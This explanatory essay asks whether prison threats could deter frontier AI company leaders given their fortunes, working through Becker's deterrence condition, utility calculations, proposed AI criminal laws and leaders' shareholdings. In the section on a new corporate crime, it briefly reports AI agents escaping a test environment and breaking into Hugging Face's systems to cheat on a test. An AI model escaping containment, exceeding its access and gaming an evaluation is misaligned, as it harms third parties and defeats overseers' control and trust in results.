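# Can the threat of prison outweigh the fortunes at stake for the leaders of frontier AI companies?

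## What would it mean for prison to offset a fortune?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders, the founders and senior executives who can decide how much risk the company takes, often own part of it, and some of their stakes are worth billions of dollars. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for people who build forbidden kinds of AI system. Whether such a threat would make a leader more careful is a question about deterrence, the effect of possible punishment on someone deciding whether to break the law.

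Suppose a company has just finished training a new model, and the law requires three more months of safety tests. A rival is about to release something similar. By skipping the tests, the company's leader can reach customers first and add $2 billion to a personal stake worth $20 billion (both figures are illustrative). Skipping them is an unsafe shortcut, which means a decision to train, use or release a model with less precaution than the law requires because doing so pays. The leader goes to prison for some years if a prosecutor proves the violation, and otherwise keeps the money.

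### Becker's condition

Economists analyse choices like this one with a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the underlying idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit Becker with putting it in formal economic terms and adding the probability of detection. In words, the threat of prison deters a person when the chance of punishment, multiplied by how bad the punishment would be for that person, exceeds what the person would gain from the offence. In symbols:

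p × d(s) > g

Here g is the gain, p is the chance of punishment, s is the length of the sentence in years, and d(s) is the disutility of imprisonment, or how bad that sentence is for the person who serves it. The expected penalty is p × d(s). The gain and the expected penalty must be in the same unit. Money is the simplest choice, and d(s) is then the most that the person would pay to avoid the sentence.

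Suppose a restaurant owner can save $3,000 by leaving a broken fire exit unrepaired. The punishment is a week in jail, which the owner would pay up to $20,000 to avoid. If inspectors catch one such owner in twenty, the expected penalty is $1,000 and the owner leaves the door broken. If they catch one in five, it is $4,000 and the owner repairs the door. The break-even probability of being caught is $3,000 divided by $20,000, or 15%. The city could also keep the lower inspection rate and lengthen the sentence until the owner would pay more than $60,000 to avoid it.

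The gain in this example is the $3,000 saved on the repair. The value of the restaurant does not count, because the owner keeps the restaurant either way. Likewise, the AI leader's marginal gain from the unsafe shortcut is $2 billion, not $22 billion.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a prison sentence has a maximum, which they interpret as life imprisonment. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the expected penalty cannot exceed the disutility of a certain life sentence. The gain has no similar limit. If a leader stands to gain more from a shortcut than they would lose from a certain life sentence, no sentence or amount of policing will satisfy the condition. Below that level, the answer depends on the size of the marginal gain, how bad prison would be for this particular person, and the probability of ending up there. A legislature can set the maximum sentence, but it can influence these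 three quantities only indirectly.

### Why a fine on the company may miss the person who decides

Polinsky and Shavell treat a fine as a transfer of money that in itself leaves society no poorer, whereas a prison sentence hurts the prisoner and costs the state money. In their model, a fine equal to the harm done is enough to make people behave as they should. But a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, so it deters too little when the harm is larger than that.

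Companies make this problem worse. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's further debts. Suppose a company worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of damage. Its shareholders lose at most $100 billion, and a leader who owns a tenth of the shares loses at most $10 billion and keeps any money already taken out of the company. The other $400 billion falls on the victims or the public. Even when the company can easily pay a fine, the leader bears only a share of it, so a $1 billion fine costs the owner of a tenth about $100 million. That is far more than a salaried manager with few shares would lose, and a founder with a very large stake may take company fines quite seriously, but $100 million is still small next to a $2 billion gain.

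Existing AI laws rely mostly on penalties of this kind, and the amounts are modest. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which would cost a leader who owns a tenth of the company at most $100,000. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. The leader's share is $120 million, or 6% of the gain in the example.

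A leader cannot dilute a prison term by passing it to the company or spreading it among the other shareholders.

### Conduct offences and result offences

The size of p depends partly on how the legislature defines the crime. A conduct offence, such as drunk driving, is complete once someone does the forbidden act, while a result offence, such as causing death by dangerous driving, also requires that the act cause harm. The difference matters a great deal for a leader who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose the leader puts the chance that the early release causes serious harm at 2%, and the chance of conviction after such harm at 50%. Then p is 1% under a result offence, but 50% under a conduct offence with the same chance of conviction. A leader who thinks the model is perfectly safe will see almost no threat in a result offence. After the very worst outcomes, there might also be no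 working court to hold the trial.

Most of the criminal law that could apply to an AI developer today depends on harm and a guilty state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practising lawyers' guide to criminal liability, explains that prosecutors generally have to prove both a wrongful act and a mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Developers often cannot predict what their models will do, so the mental-state requirement arguably shields them. Two older cases show how hard it has been to convict the makers of dangerous technology. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money instead of fixing it, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis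 for charging the company or its engineers and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

Earlier warnings can change the outcome of a criminal case. In *People v. Knoller*, a California jury convicted a woman of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times before, and she had kept walking them unmuzzled through her building. The California Supreme Court held that the crime requires awareness of endangering another person's life, but not a wish to kill. Leaders of AI companies have warned in public that their technology could be catastrophic, but those warnings alone probably wouldn't be enough to make them liable. In Just Security's reading of the cases, liability depends on how a defendant responded to specific, foreseeable dangers, and a general statement that AI is risky is much less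 specific than 30 incidents involving the same two dogs.

Prosecutors face an even higher hurdle when a customer misuses the model, because they have to show that the developer meant to help the crime. The US Justice Department dropped its case against FedEx over shipments for illegal online pharmacies four days into the trial, although the department said officials had repeatedly warned the company.

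### The case for a new corporate crime

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow who formerly worked on workplace manslaughter law in Australia, argues that this leaves a gap. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), an essay for Tech Policy Press, responds to an incident in July 2026. Agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person and has no guilty mind for a court to find. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue, which Slabe regards as a rational choice for a smaller firm that depends on the rest of the industry.

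Slabe accepts that civil damages have a role, mainly in compensating victims, but objects that they move money between two parties without marking the conduct as wrong. A criminal court can condemn a company publicly, order it to withdraw a model, and put it on probation while it builds a proper compliance programme. Better reporting rules, such as those in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would give the public more information about what happened, but in Slabe's view they cannot do what a criminal court can.

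Slabe proposes a result offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Use inside the company would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Placing the burden of proving this on the company makes sense because it holds the evidence about its own safeguards. The proposal is based on a British offence of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

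Polinsky and Shavell show theoretically that when the punishment is prison, a rule that punishes only people who fall below a standard of care works better than one that punishes everyone who causes harm. If the sentence is severe enough, everyone meets the standard and the state never has to jail anybody. But this result assumes that punishment is certain, and Slabe expects few convictions for offences of this type.

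As Slabe describes the offence, the defendant is the company, so a conviction would hurt leaders through their shares and reputations but would not imprison them. Slabe also cites precedents for personal liability. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). In both cases employees had committed the violation, and the prosecution did not need to show that the officer took part or knew, though an officer could escape liability by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it. The Australian workplace offences go further and expose officers to as much as 25 years in prison where negligence causes a death. In American law, however, the Supreme Court presumes that prosecutors must prove fault where penalties are severe, so a legislature that raises s may also lower p.

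### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most severe current proposal punishes conduct instead. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter.

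*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, lists a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to get around the bill's rules. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the bill's design, since prosecutors can bring a nuclear weapons case before any weapon is detonated.

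Dissolution could matter to a leader even without the prison term. If the shares in the earlier example became worthless, a convicted leader would lose the original $20 billion stake as well as the extra $2 billion. On money alone, the shortcut would stop paying once the chance of conviction passed about 9%, because a 9% chance of losing $20 billion about equals a 91% chance of gaining $2 billion. A leader who had already sold most of the shares would have much less to lose.

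The bill's definitions are broad. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen notes that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to deceive humans and the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already make. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a leader would find it harder to escape them by denying any intent to break the law.

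That breadth affects both sides of Becker's condition. It makes a violation easier to prove, but it also increases what a leader gives up by obeying. A leader who has to run three months of tests loses a few months' advantage, while one who has to stop building advanced models altogether may lose much of the company's value and so has more to gain by disobeying.

The bill has not become law. When the sponsors unveiled it, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, asked for a more measured approach. By November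 Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. This narrower ban would let companies keep selling their existing models, so a leader would give up less by obeying it. How much less depends on what share of the company's value rests on AI that can improve itself.

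## How much do the leaders stand to gain, and in what form?

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The listing put a public price on the holdings of the company's seven co-founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each was left with between 237 and 241 million shares. At about $85 a share, each stake was worth roughly $20 billion on paper.

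The Anthropic co-founders' holdings are almost entirely ordinary stock, which rises and falls in value with the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, estimated that each founder held about 1.4% of the company, counting every share that Anthropic might eventually have to issue. Stock options and shares about to vest made up about 1% of each holding. At the price private investors paid in May and June, each holding was worth about $14 billion.

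*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17 and fell 8.5% the next day, to $88.91. That fall cost each founder about $2 billion on paper, as much as the leader in the earlier example gained by skipping the safety tests.

The founders cannot yet sell most of their shares. Each sold about 3.38 million in the offering, for about $280 million, and agreed not to sell the rest for up to 365 days from 18 November. This lockup could end earlier, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and the founders may be able to sell a portion after about 180 days. Until they can sell, they bear the full effect of any collapse in the price of the shares they still hold.

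All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Canelakes reports that the Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion at the offering price. However, Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. A founder who kept the pledge in full would have about $4 billion left at November's price. That founder would also keep only a fifth of any later gain, but one who cares a great deal about the recipients may also value the gains that go to them.

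### OpenAI's president and chief executive

Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, so he owned about 3.5% of it. He also testified that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). He was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused him and the chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission to enrich themselves.

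Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes Musk's lawyer asking Brockman why he had not donated most of this to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The lawyer also confronted him with a line from his private journal of 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The line suggests that Brockman was thinking about a personal fortune when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. It is weak evidence of what he wants now, since it is nine years old and opposing lawyers selected it. When the lawyer asked whether such a large stake breached his duty to humanity, Brockman said no. He argued that OpenAI had "created the most well-resourced nonprofit in history", according to Quartz. OpenAI valued the foundation's own stake at about $200 billion.

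Brockman's fortune is harder to price and to sell than an Anthropic founder's. Altman ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026, according to a September report, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). The $30 billion estimate of Brockman's fortune therefore depends on what private investors have paid for other OpenAI shares.

Altman is unusual in having no direct stake in OpenAI. He has only what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. He said in an interview that he regretted not taking stock, partly because not having it had made people trust him less (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

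Sam Altman has money in companies that deal with OpenAI. A document shown in court in May put those holdings at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion, a fusion power company that has agreed to supply OpenAI with energy. Altman testified that he had recused himself from the Helion deal on both sides. OpenAI's growth could still raise the value of these companies, but releasing a model early would affect them much less directly than it would OpenAI's own shares.

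### Owners of larger companies, and their employees

Musk's stake is far larger. His AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and SpaceX went public that summer. In May he owned about 5.1 billion SpaceX shares, plus roughly 350 million options to buy more at $8.39 each, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Trillionaire Milestone Is Step Closer With SpaceX Filing* (2026). The shares alone were worth about $825 billion in late June, according to Gioino's *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (2026). At the same share price, the options would add around $55 billion.

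SpaceX has also promised Musk a billion conditional shares, worth $165 billion at the June price. According to Fortune (2026), the award is split into 15 nearly equal parts of about 67 million shares. Each part requires SpaceX to reach a higher market value, up to $7.5 trillion for the last one, and none vests until a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. A separate award of about 300 million shares depends on putting giant data centres in space. Awards like these pay nothing for moderate success, which can change a person's appetite for risk. But releasing an AI model three months early would do very little to bring a Martian colony closer, so the Mars award adds almost nothing to what Musk would gain from such a shortcut.

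Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, owns less than 15% of the company. Even 10% of a company worth $1 trillion would be $100 billion. But most of Meta's income comes from advertising, so a successful AI model would probably raise its value by a smaller proportion than it would raise Anthropic's.

The heads of some other leading laboratories are employees. The chief executive of Google DeepMind, for example, answers to the management of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Such employees can become very rich through salaries, bonuses and shares in the parent company, but they own a tiny part of what they build. If a laboratory head holds $200 million of shares in a parent company worth $4 trillion, and an early release adds $40 billion to the company's value, the shares rise by 1% and the laboratory head gains $2 million. A promotion or a bonus could easily be worth more.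 This person looks much easier to deter with prison than a founder, at least where money is the motive.

Much of the financial pressure to move fast may come from shareholders who would never face a prison sentence. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon and Google together held stakes worth about $316 billion, more than twice the seven founders' combined stake.

### Why the whole stake is the wrong number

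An Anthropic founder who obeys a safety law keeps the $20 billion, so the threat of prison has to outweigh only the extra gain from breaking the law, not the whole fortune.

Suppose that releasing a model three months early would raise the company's value by 5%. A leader with a $20 billion stake would gain an extra $1 billion. The table applies the same 5% to the other stakes.

| Leader | Value of stake | Date of figure | Gain from a 5% rise |
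| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each Anthropic co-founder | about $20 billion | November 2026 | $1 billion |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | nearly $30 billion | May 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX, including xAI) | about $825 billion | June 2026 | $41 billion |

Musk's figure is probably too high, because it is calculated as if one AI model would also raise the value of the rocket and satellite businesses. The February merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which made xAI a fifth of the combined company. If that proportion still held in June, a 5% rise in the value of the AI business would raise the whole company's value by 1%, and Musk would gain about $8 billion.

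The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on how long the advantage lasts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin (a profit measure that leaves out some costs) of 11%. That comes to about $1.8 billion of profit. If an early release earned the company a whole extra quarter's profit before rivals caught up completely, a founder with 1.4% of the company would gain about $26 million. For the founder to gain $1 billion, investors would have to believe that three months' lead will bring the company more customers, or better models, for years.

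A leader might well believe this. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals without it. On that view, a short delay could be very expensive. Suppose a founder thinks that three months of tests would raise the chance of losing the race by 10 percentage points, and that losing would wipe out half the company's value. Obeying the law would then cost, on average, 5% of the founder's $20 billion stake, which is $1 billion again. If the chance rose by 40 points, it would cost $4 billion. A founder would need an extreme view of the race to put the cost of three months' delay anywhere near the full $20 billion.

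Only a ban would make the gain from breaking a law close to the value of a leader's whole stake. If a law against self-improving AI removed 60% of Anthropic's value, a founder with a $20 billion stake would lose $12 billion by obeying it.

### What a catastrophe would do to the stake

A shortcut can also go wrong and reduce the value of the leader's shares. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A leader who thinks only about money should subtract the possible loss in share value from the gain.

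Let V be the value of the stake, u the proportional rise if the shortcut succeeds, q the extra chance of a catastrophe that the shortcut creates, and L the proportion of the stake that a catastrophe would destroy. Before any punishment, the average gain is:

g = (1 − q) × u × V − q × L × V

If a leader holds a $20 billion stake, skipping the tests raises its value by 5%, and a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, then a 1% increase in the risk of catastrophe reduces the expected gain from $1 billion to $790 million. A 2% increase reduces it to $580 million. The gain reaches zero at about 4.8%, and above that the leader would do better financially to run the tests even if there were no law.

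If the catastrophe would destroy only 30% of the company's value, as a serious but survivable accident might, the leader can expect to profit from the shortcut until the risk reaches about 14%. The leader also relies on their own estimate of this risk, q, which may be much too low. A leader who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway may think their own shortcut adds hardly any risk.

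V multiplies both parts of the formula, so it does not change the extra risk at which the gain reaches zero. A founder with $20 billion of shares and an employee with $200,000 would both break even at 4.8%. V does matter once prison is included, because both face the same possible number of years for very different gains. At an extra risk of 1%, the founder gains $790 million on average and the employee gains $7,900.

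A large stake therefore gives a leader some reason to avoid disasters, but it is a poor substitute for a law. Limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the value of the shares, so the formula gives the same result whether a catastrophe does $1 trillion or $50 trillion of damage to other people. A founder who sold half their shares after the lockup would halve both this incentive and their gain from any later shortcut.

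### Control is worth something too

Some leaders want to run their company as well as own part of it, and several have arranged to keep control whatever happens to their wealth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single "Class F" share, owned by a company that the seven founders run together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to any money. Lichtenberg notes that the founders could keep these votes even after giving away 98% of their stock, so the charitable pledge would not weaken their control of Anthropic. The share lapses only if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

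A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, limits the founders' power by electing a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to largely run the company for as long as they stay.

Musk's control of SpaceX is more complete. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), mainly through special shares that carry ten votes each. The holders of those shares also elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus. Associated Press' *A look at the SpaceX IPO by the numbers* (2026) reports that Musk owned more than 90% of the special shares in May. Zuckerberg, too, has more than half of the votes at Meta. Ordinary shareholders who thought either man was taking too much risk could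 sell their shares, but they could not outvote him.

Altman runs OpenAI without holding voting control. Its board removed him in 2023, and he returned five days later after employees protested. When an interviewer asked him in September 2026 whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" than money, and that he also wanted interesting work and to leave a mark. Control was also at the centre of his falling-out with Musk. Altman testified that Musk had insisted in 2017 on complete control of a planned for-profit arm (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). By Altman's account, when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk replied that perhaps he should pass it on to his children.

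The marginal gain should include control of the company, because a careful leader may lose it. If a rival wins, the slower company might be sold, its board might replace the chief executive, or the leader might stay in charge of a firm that no longer matters much. Suppose a leader would give up $5 billion to remain at the head of a leading AI company, and believes that running the tests raises the chance of losing that position by 10 percentage points. Control then adds $500 million to the gain from skipping them. Outsiders can't observe how much a leader values control, and for someone like Altman, who has almost no shares, it may be most of what is at stake.

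The same attachment makes prison worse, because a leader would find it very hard to run a company from a cell. Musk's awards vest only if he still works for SpaceX when its board certifies that he has met the conditions. If one of Anthropic's founders were imprisoned, the other six would be more than enough to keep the group's controlling share, but the convicted founder would lose a great deal of personal influence.

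## How large a chance of prison would outweigh ten billion dollars?

The earlier examples of the restaurant owner and the AI leader compared gains and penalties in dollars. This works well for the restaurant owner because the sums are fairly small, but badly for a leader who already has $20 billion, because another $10 billion might change that person's life much less than 20 years in prison would. Economists handle this with a utility function, a formula that turns a person's circumstances into a number measuring how well off they are.

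### Utility and diminishing marginal utility

An extra $20,000 a year would let someone living on $20,000 move somewhere better and stop worrying about the rent, but someone who spends $500 million a year would not notice it. This is diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of each extra dollar to matter less as a person gets richer. A utility function specifies how quickly the importance of an extra dollar falls.

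No chance of prison would outweigh ten billion dollars if utility were linear. Utility would then equal the amount spent, so a billionaire would value an extra dollar as much as a poor person does.

Logarithmic utility is defined as u(c) = ln(c), where c is a year's spending and ln is the natural logarithm. Equal percentage increases in spending add equal amounts of utility. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds 0.69, and so does going from $500 million to $1 billion. When a person's spending doubles, each further dollar adds half as much utility.

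Both belong to a family of functions with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The number γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra money loses its value. At γ = 0, utility is linear. At γ = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm is used instead. At γ = 2, the function becomes u(c) = −1/c, and doubling a person's spending makes each further dollar matter a quarter as much. Utility is then always negative, which doesn't affect the decision because only the differences between outcomes matter. Since it can't rise above zero, there is a limit to how much any fortune can improve a person's life.

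The name refers to risk because the same curve describes how a person feels about gambles. A coin toss that leaves someone with either $30 billion or $10 billion is as good as a certain $20 billion under linear utility, $17.3 billion under logarithmic utility, and $15 billion at γ = 2. Becker (1968) quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who called even fair gambling an "economic blunder" because of diminishing marginal utility.

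### The break-even probability for a $20 billion leader

A hypothetical leader has $20 billion and 40 years to live, and so can spend $500 million a year. An unsafe shortcut would add $10 billion, raising this to $750 million a year, and the leader would keep the extra money even if convicted. The sentence would be 20 years, and the leader considers a year in prison exactly as good as a year of freedom with $20,000 to spend.

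A $10 billion gain is ten times the $1 billion in the earlier example of a three-month head start, and closer to the $12 billion cost of obeying a ban on self-improving AI.

To find the break-even probability, divide the utility that the shortcut adds over 40 years by the utility that 20 years in prison would take away:

break-even probability = 40 × [u(750 million) − u(500 million)] / (20 × [u(750 million) − u(20,000)])

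If utility is linear in spending, the shortcut adds $250 million a year for 40 years, or $10 billion. Each year in prison replaces $750 million of spending with the equivalent of $20,000, so a 20-year sentence costs just under $15 billion. Dividing 10 by 15 gives a break-even chance of prison of about 67%.

With logarithmic utility, raising spending by half adds ln(1.5), or 0.405, to utility each year, which comes to 16.2 over 40 years. Spending of $750 million is 37,500 times as large as $20,000, so each year in prison lowers utility by ln(37,500), or 10.53, and 20 years lower it by 210.6. The break-even probability is 16.2 divided by 210.6, or about 8%.

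At γ = 2, the shortcut adds 1/500 million − 1/750 million = 1/1.5 billion to utility each year, or about 0.000000027 over 40 years. A year in prison lowers utility by almost exactly 1/20,000, so 20 years lower it by 0.001. The break-even probability of a 20-year sentence is therefore about 0.003%, or 1 in 37,500.

| Utility function | Break-even probability | Most the leader would pay out of $30 billion to avoid a certain 20-year sentence |
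| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | about 67% | $15 billion |
| Logarithmic | about 8% | all but $155 million |
| Constant relative risk aversion of 2 | about 0.003% | all but $1.6 million |

The last column shows why using dollars in Becker's condition can be misleading. Under logarithmic utility, the leader would pay about $29.8 billion to stay out of prison. Dividing the $10 billion gain by that sum gives 34%, more than four times the correct answer. The division counts every dollar equally, but giving up the last few billion of a fortune hurts far more than giving up the first few.

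Curvature also affects whether prison can outweigh an enormous gain. With linear utility, even a guaranteed 20-year sentence would fail to deter this leader if the gain exceeded $20 billion. With logarithmic utility, the gain would have to exceed $500 trillion. At γ = 2, utility from money has an upper limit, so no gain would be large enough, and even a 0.008% chance of prison would outweigh an infinite fortune.

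### How much the assumptions matter

A lower chance of prison would be enough to outweigh a smaller gain. The table uses the same $20 billion fortune and 20-year sentence, and adds the gains of $1 billion and $2 billion from the earlier examples.

| Gain from the shortcut | Linear | Logarithmic | Constant relative risk aversion of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.0004% |
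| $2 billion | 18% | 1.9% | 0.0007% |
| $10 billion | 67% | 7.7% | 0.003% |

For the $10 billion gain under logarithmic utility, cutting the sentence from 20 years to five raises the break-even probability to 31%, and cutting it to two raises it to 77%. Even if conviction were certain, deterring the leader would take a sentence of at least about a year and a half, or a little over 13 years under linear utility. These figures give a prison year two decades away the same weight as one that starts tomorrow, although many people discount the distant future.

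The value of a prison year is invented, and it matters much more under some utility functions than others. If a year in prison were as good as a free year on $200,000, the break-even probability under logarithmic utility would rise only from 7.7% to 9.9%, but at γ = 2 it would rise tenfold, to 0.03%. A leader could hardly estimate even that small a chance, so deterring a leader with γ = 2 would depend mainly on whether they took the possibility of prison seriously at all.

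The linear result depends heavily on the assumption that the leader spends $750 million in each free year and gets no benefit from money left unspent during the prison years. If the leader could save that money and spend $1.5 billion a year after release, the break-even probability under logarithmic utility would be 8.2% instead of 7.7%. But under linear utility the threat would disappear, because the leader would still get to spend the whole $30 billion, and someone who values every dollar equally does not mind waiting to spend it.

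Linear utility is hard to believe for personal spending at this level, because it implies that a person gets 1,000 times as much benefit from spending $500 million a year as from spending $500,000. It is more believable for a leader who wants the money for a very large project, such as building more data centres or funding a charity, because the second $10 billion might achieve nearly as much as the first.

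### A founder who is not rich yet

Another founder has $1 million, or $25,000 a year for 40 years. The unsafe shortcut would turn this into $20 billion, or $500 million a year. The prison sentence and the value of a year in prison stay the same, and the founder again keeps the fortune after a conviction.

Under logarithmic utility, the shortcut multiplies the founder's spending by 20,000, which adds ln(20,000), or 9.90, to utility each year and 396 over 40 years. A year in prison subtracts ln(25,000), or 10.13, so 20 years subtract 203. The break-even probability of conviction is therefore 196%, which means even certain conviction would not deter this founder. Under this function, 20 years in prison and 20 years of spending $500 million a year are as good as 40 years of spending $3.2 million a year, while the careful choice offers $25,000 a year.

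The next table shows how the chance of prison needed to deter the founder changes with the founder's starting wealth. In every row, the shortcut leads to the same $20 billion. Where the needed chance is above 100%, even a certain 20-year sentence would not deter the founder.

| Wealth before the shortcut | Logarithmic | Constant relative risk aversion of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 196% | 160% |
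| $100 million | 105% | 1.6% |
| $1 billion | 59% | 0.15% |
| $10 billion | 14% | 0.008% |

People who are not yet rich can therefore be harder to deter than billionaires. A billionaire already has nearly everything money can buy, so more money adds little, while prison would take away years of a very comfortable life. The founder with $1 million stands to gain almost all the benefits of wealth and has much less to lose.

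The $1 million case exaggerates this, because a capable AI founder could also earn a good salary. If the founder could count on $300,000 a year for life whatever happened to the company, the break-even probability would still be 145% under logarithmic utility, but at γ = 2 it would fall from 160% to 12%. A legal system might conceivably achieve a 12% chance of prison, although that is thousands of times higher than the figure for the leader with $20 billion.

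Most people would probably refuse 20 certain years in prison, however much money they would have afterward. Logarithmic utility gives that answer for the $1 million founder only if a year in prison is as bad as living on $1.25 for a year outside it. So either extra money loses its value faster than the logarithm implies, or a lower living standard poorly represents the harm of prison. I give more weight to the ranking of the founders than to the exact percentages.

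### Does prison cost the rich more?

According to a summary in *Law and Economics* (Donohue, 1988), the economist John Lott starts from the premise that a year in jail punishes a rich defendant more heavily than a poor one, because the rich defendant presumably gives up higher earnings. Equal sentences would then deter the rich more strongly. *Should the Wealthy Be Able to "Buy Justice"?* (Lott, 1987) argues that letting wealthy defendants pay for better lawyers can be consistent with efficient punishment, because their lower chance of conviction offsets the heavier punishment of each year in jail.

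In *Do We Punish High Income Criminals Too Heavily?*, Lott (1992) later added the earnings that people lose after prison. He reported that leaving these out greatly understates the financial penalty for a crime, and that the total penalty rises steeply with income. Where he had evidence on the chance of conviction, criminals with the highest incomes faced the highest expected penalties.

Nuno Garoupa and Hugh Gravelle rejected the conclusion about lawyers in *Efficient deterrence does not require that the wealthy should be able to buy justice*. They show that buying a lower chance of conviction can never make the expected punishment equal at every income. A limit on legal spending would deter some people too much, so that they avoid acts whose benefits exceed the harm, but it would leave fewer people deterred too little. For a leader deciding whether to skip safety tests, too much deterrence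 might mean delaying a safe model, and too little might mean a disaster. Good lawyers could easily make the difference in the $20 billion case, where an expensive defence that cut the chance of prison from 10% to 5% would take the leader from above the logarithmic break-even probability to below it.

The prospect of lost earnings deters founders less than employees. A salaried laboratory head who goes to prison loses the salary and may never get a similar job again, but a founder's shares can keep rising in value during the sentence. The founder mostly loses the freedom to enjoy the money and the power to run the company.

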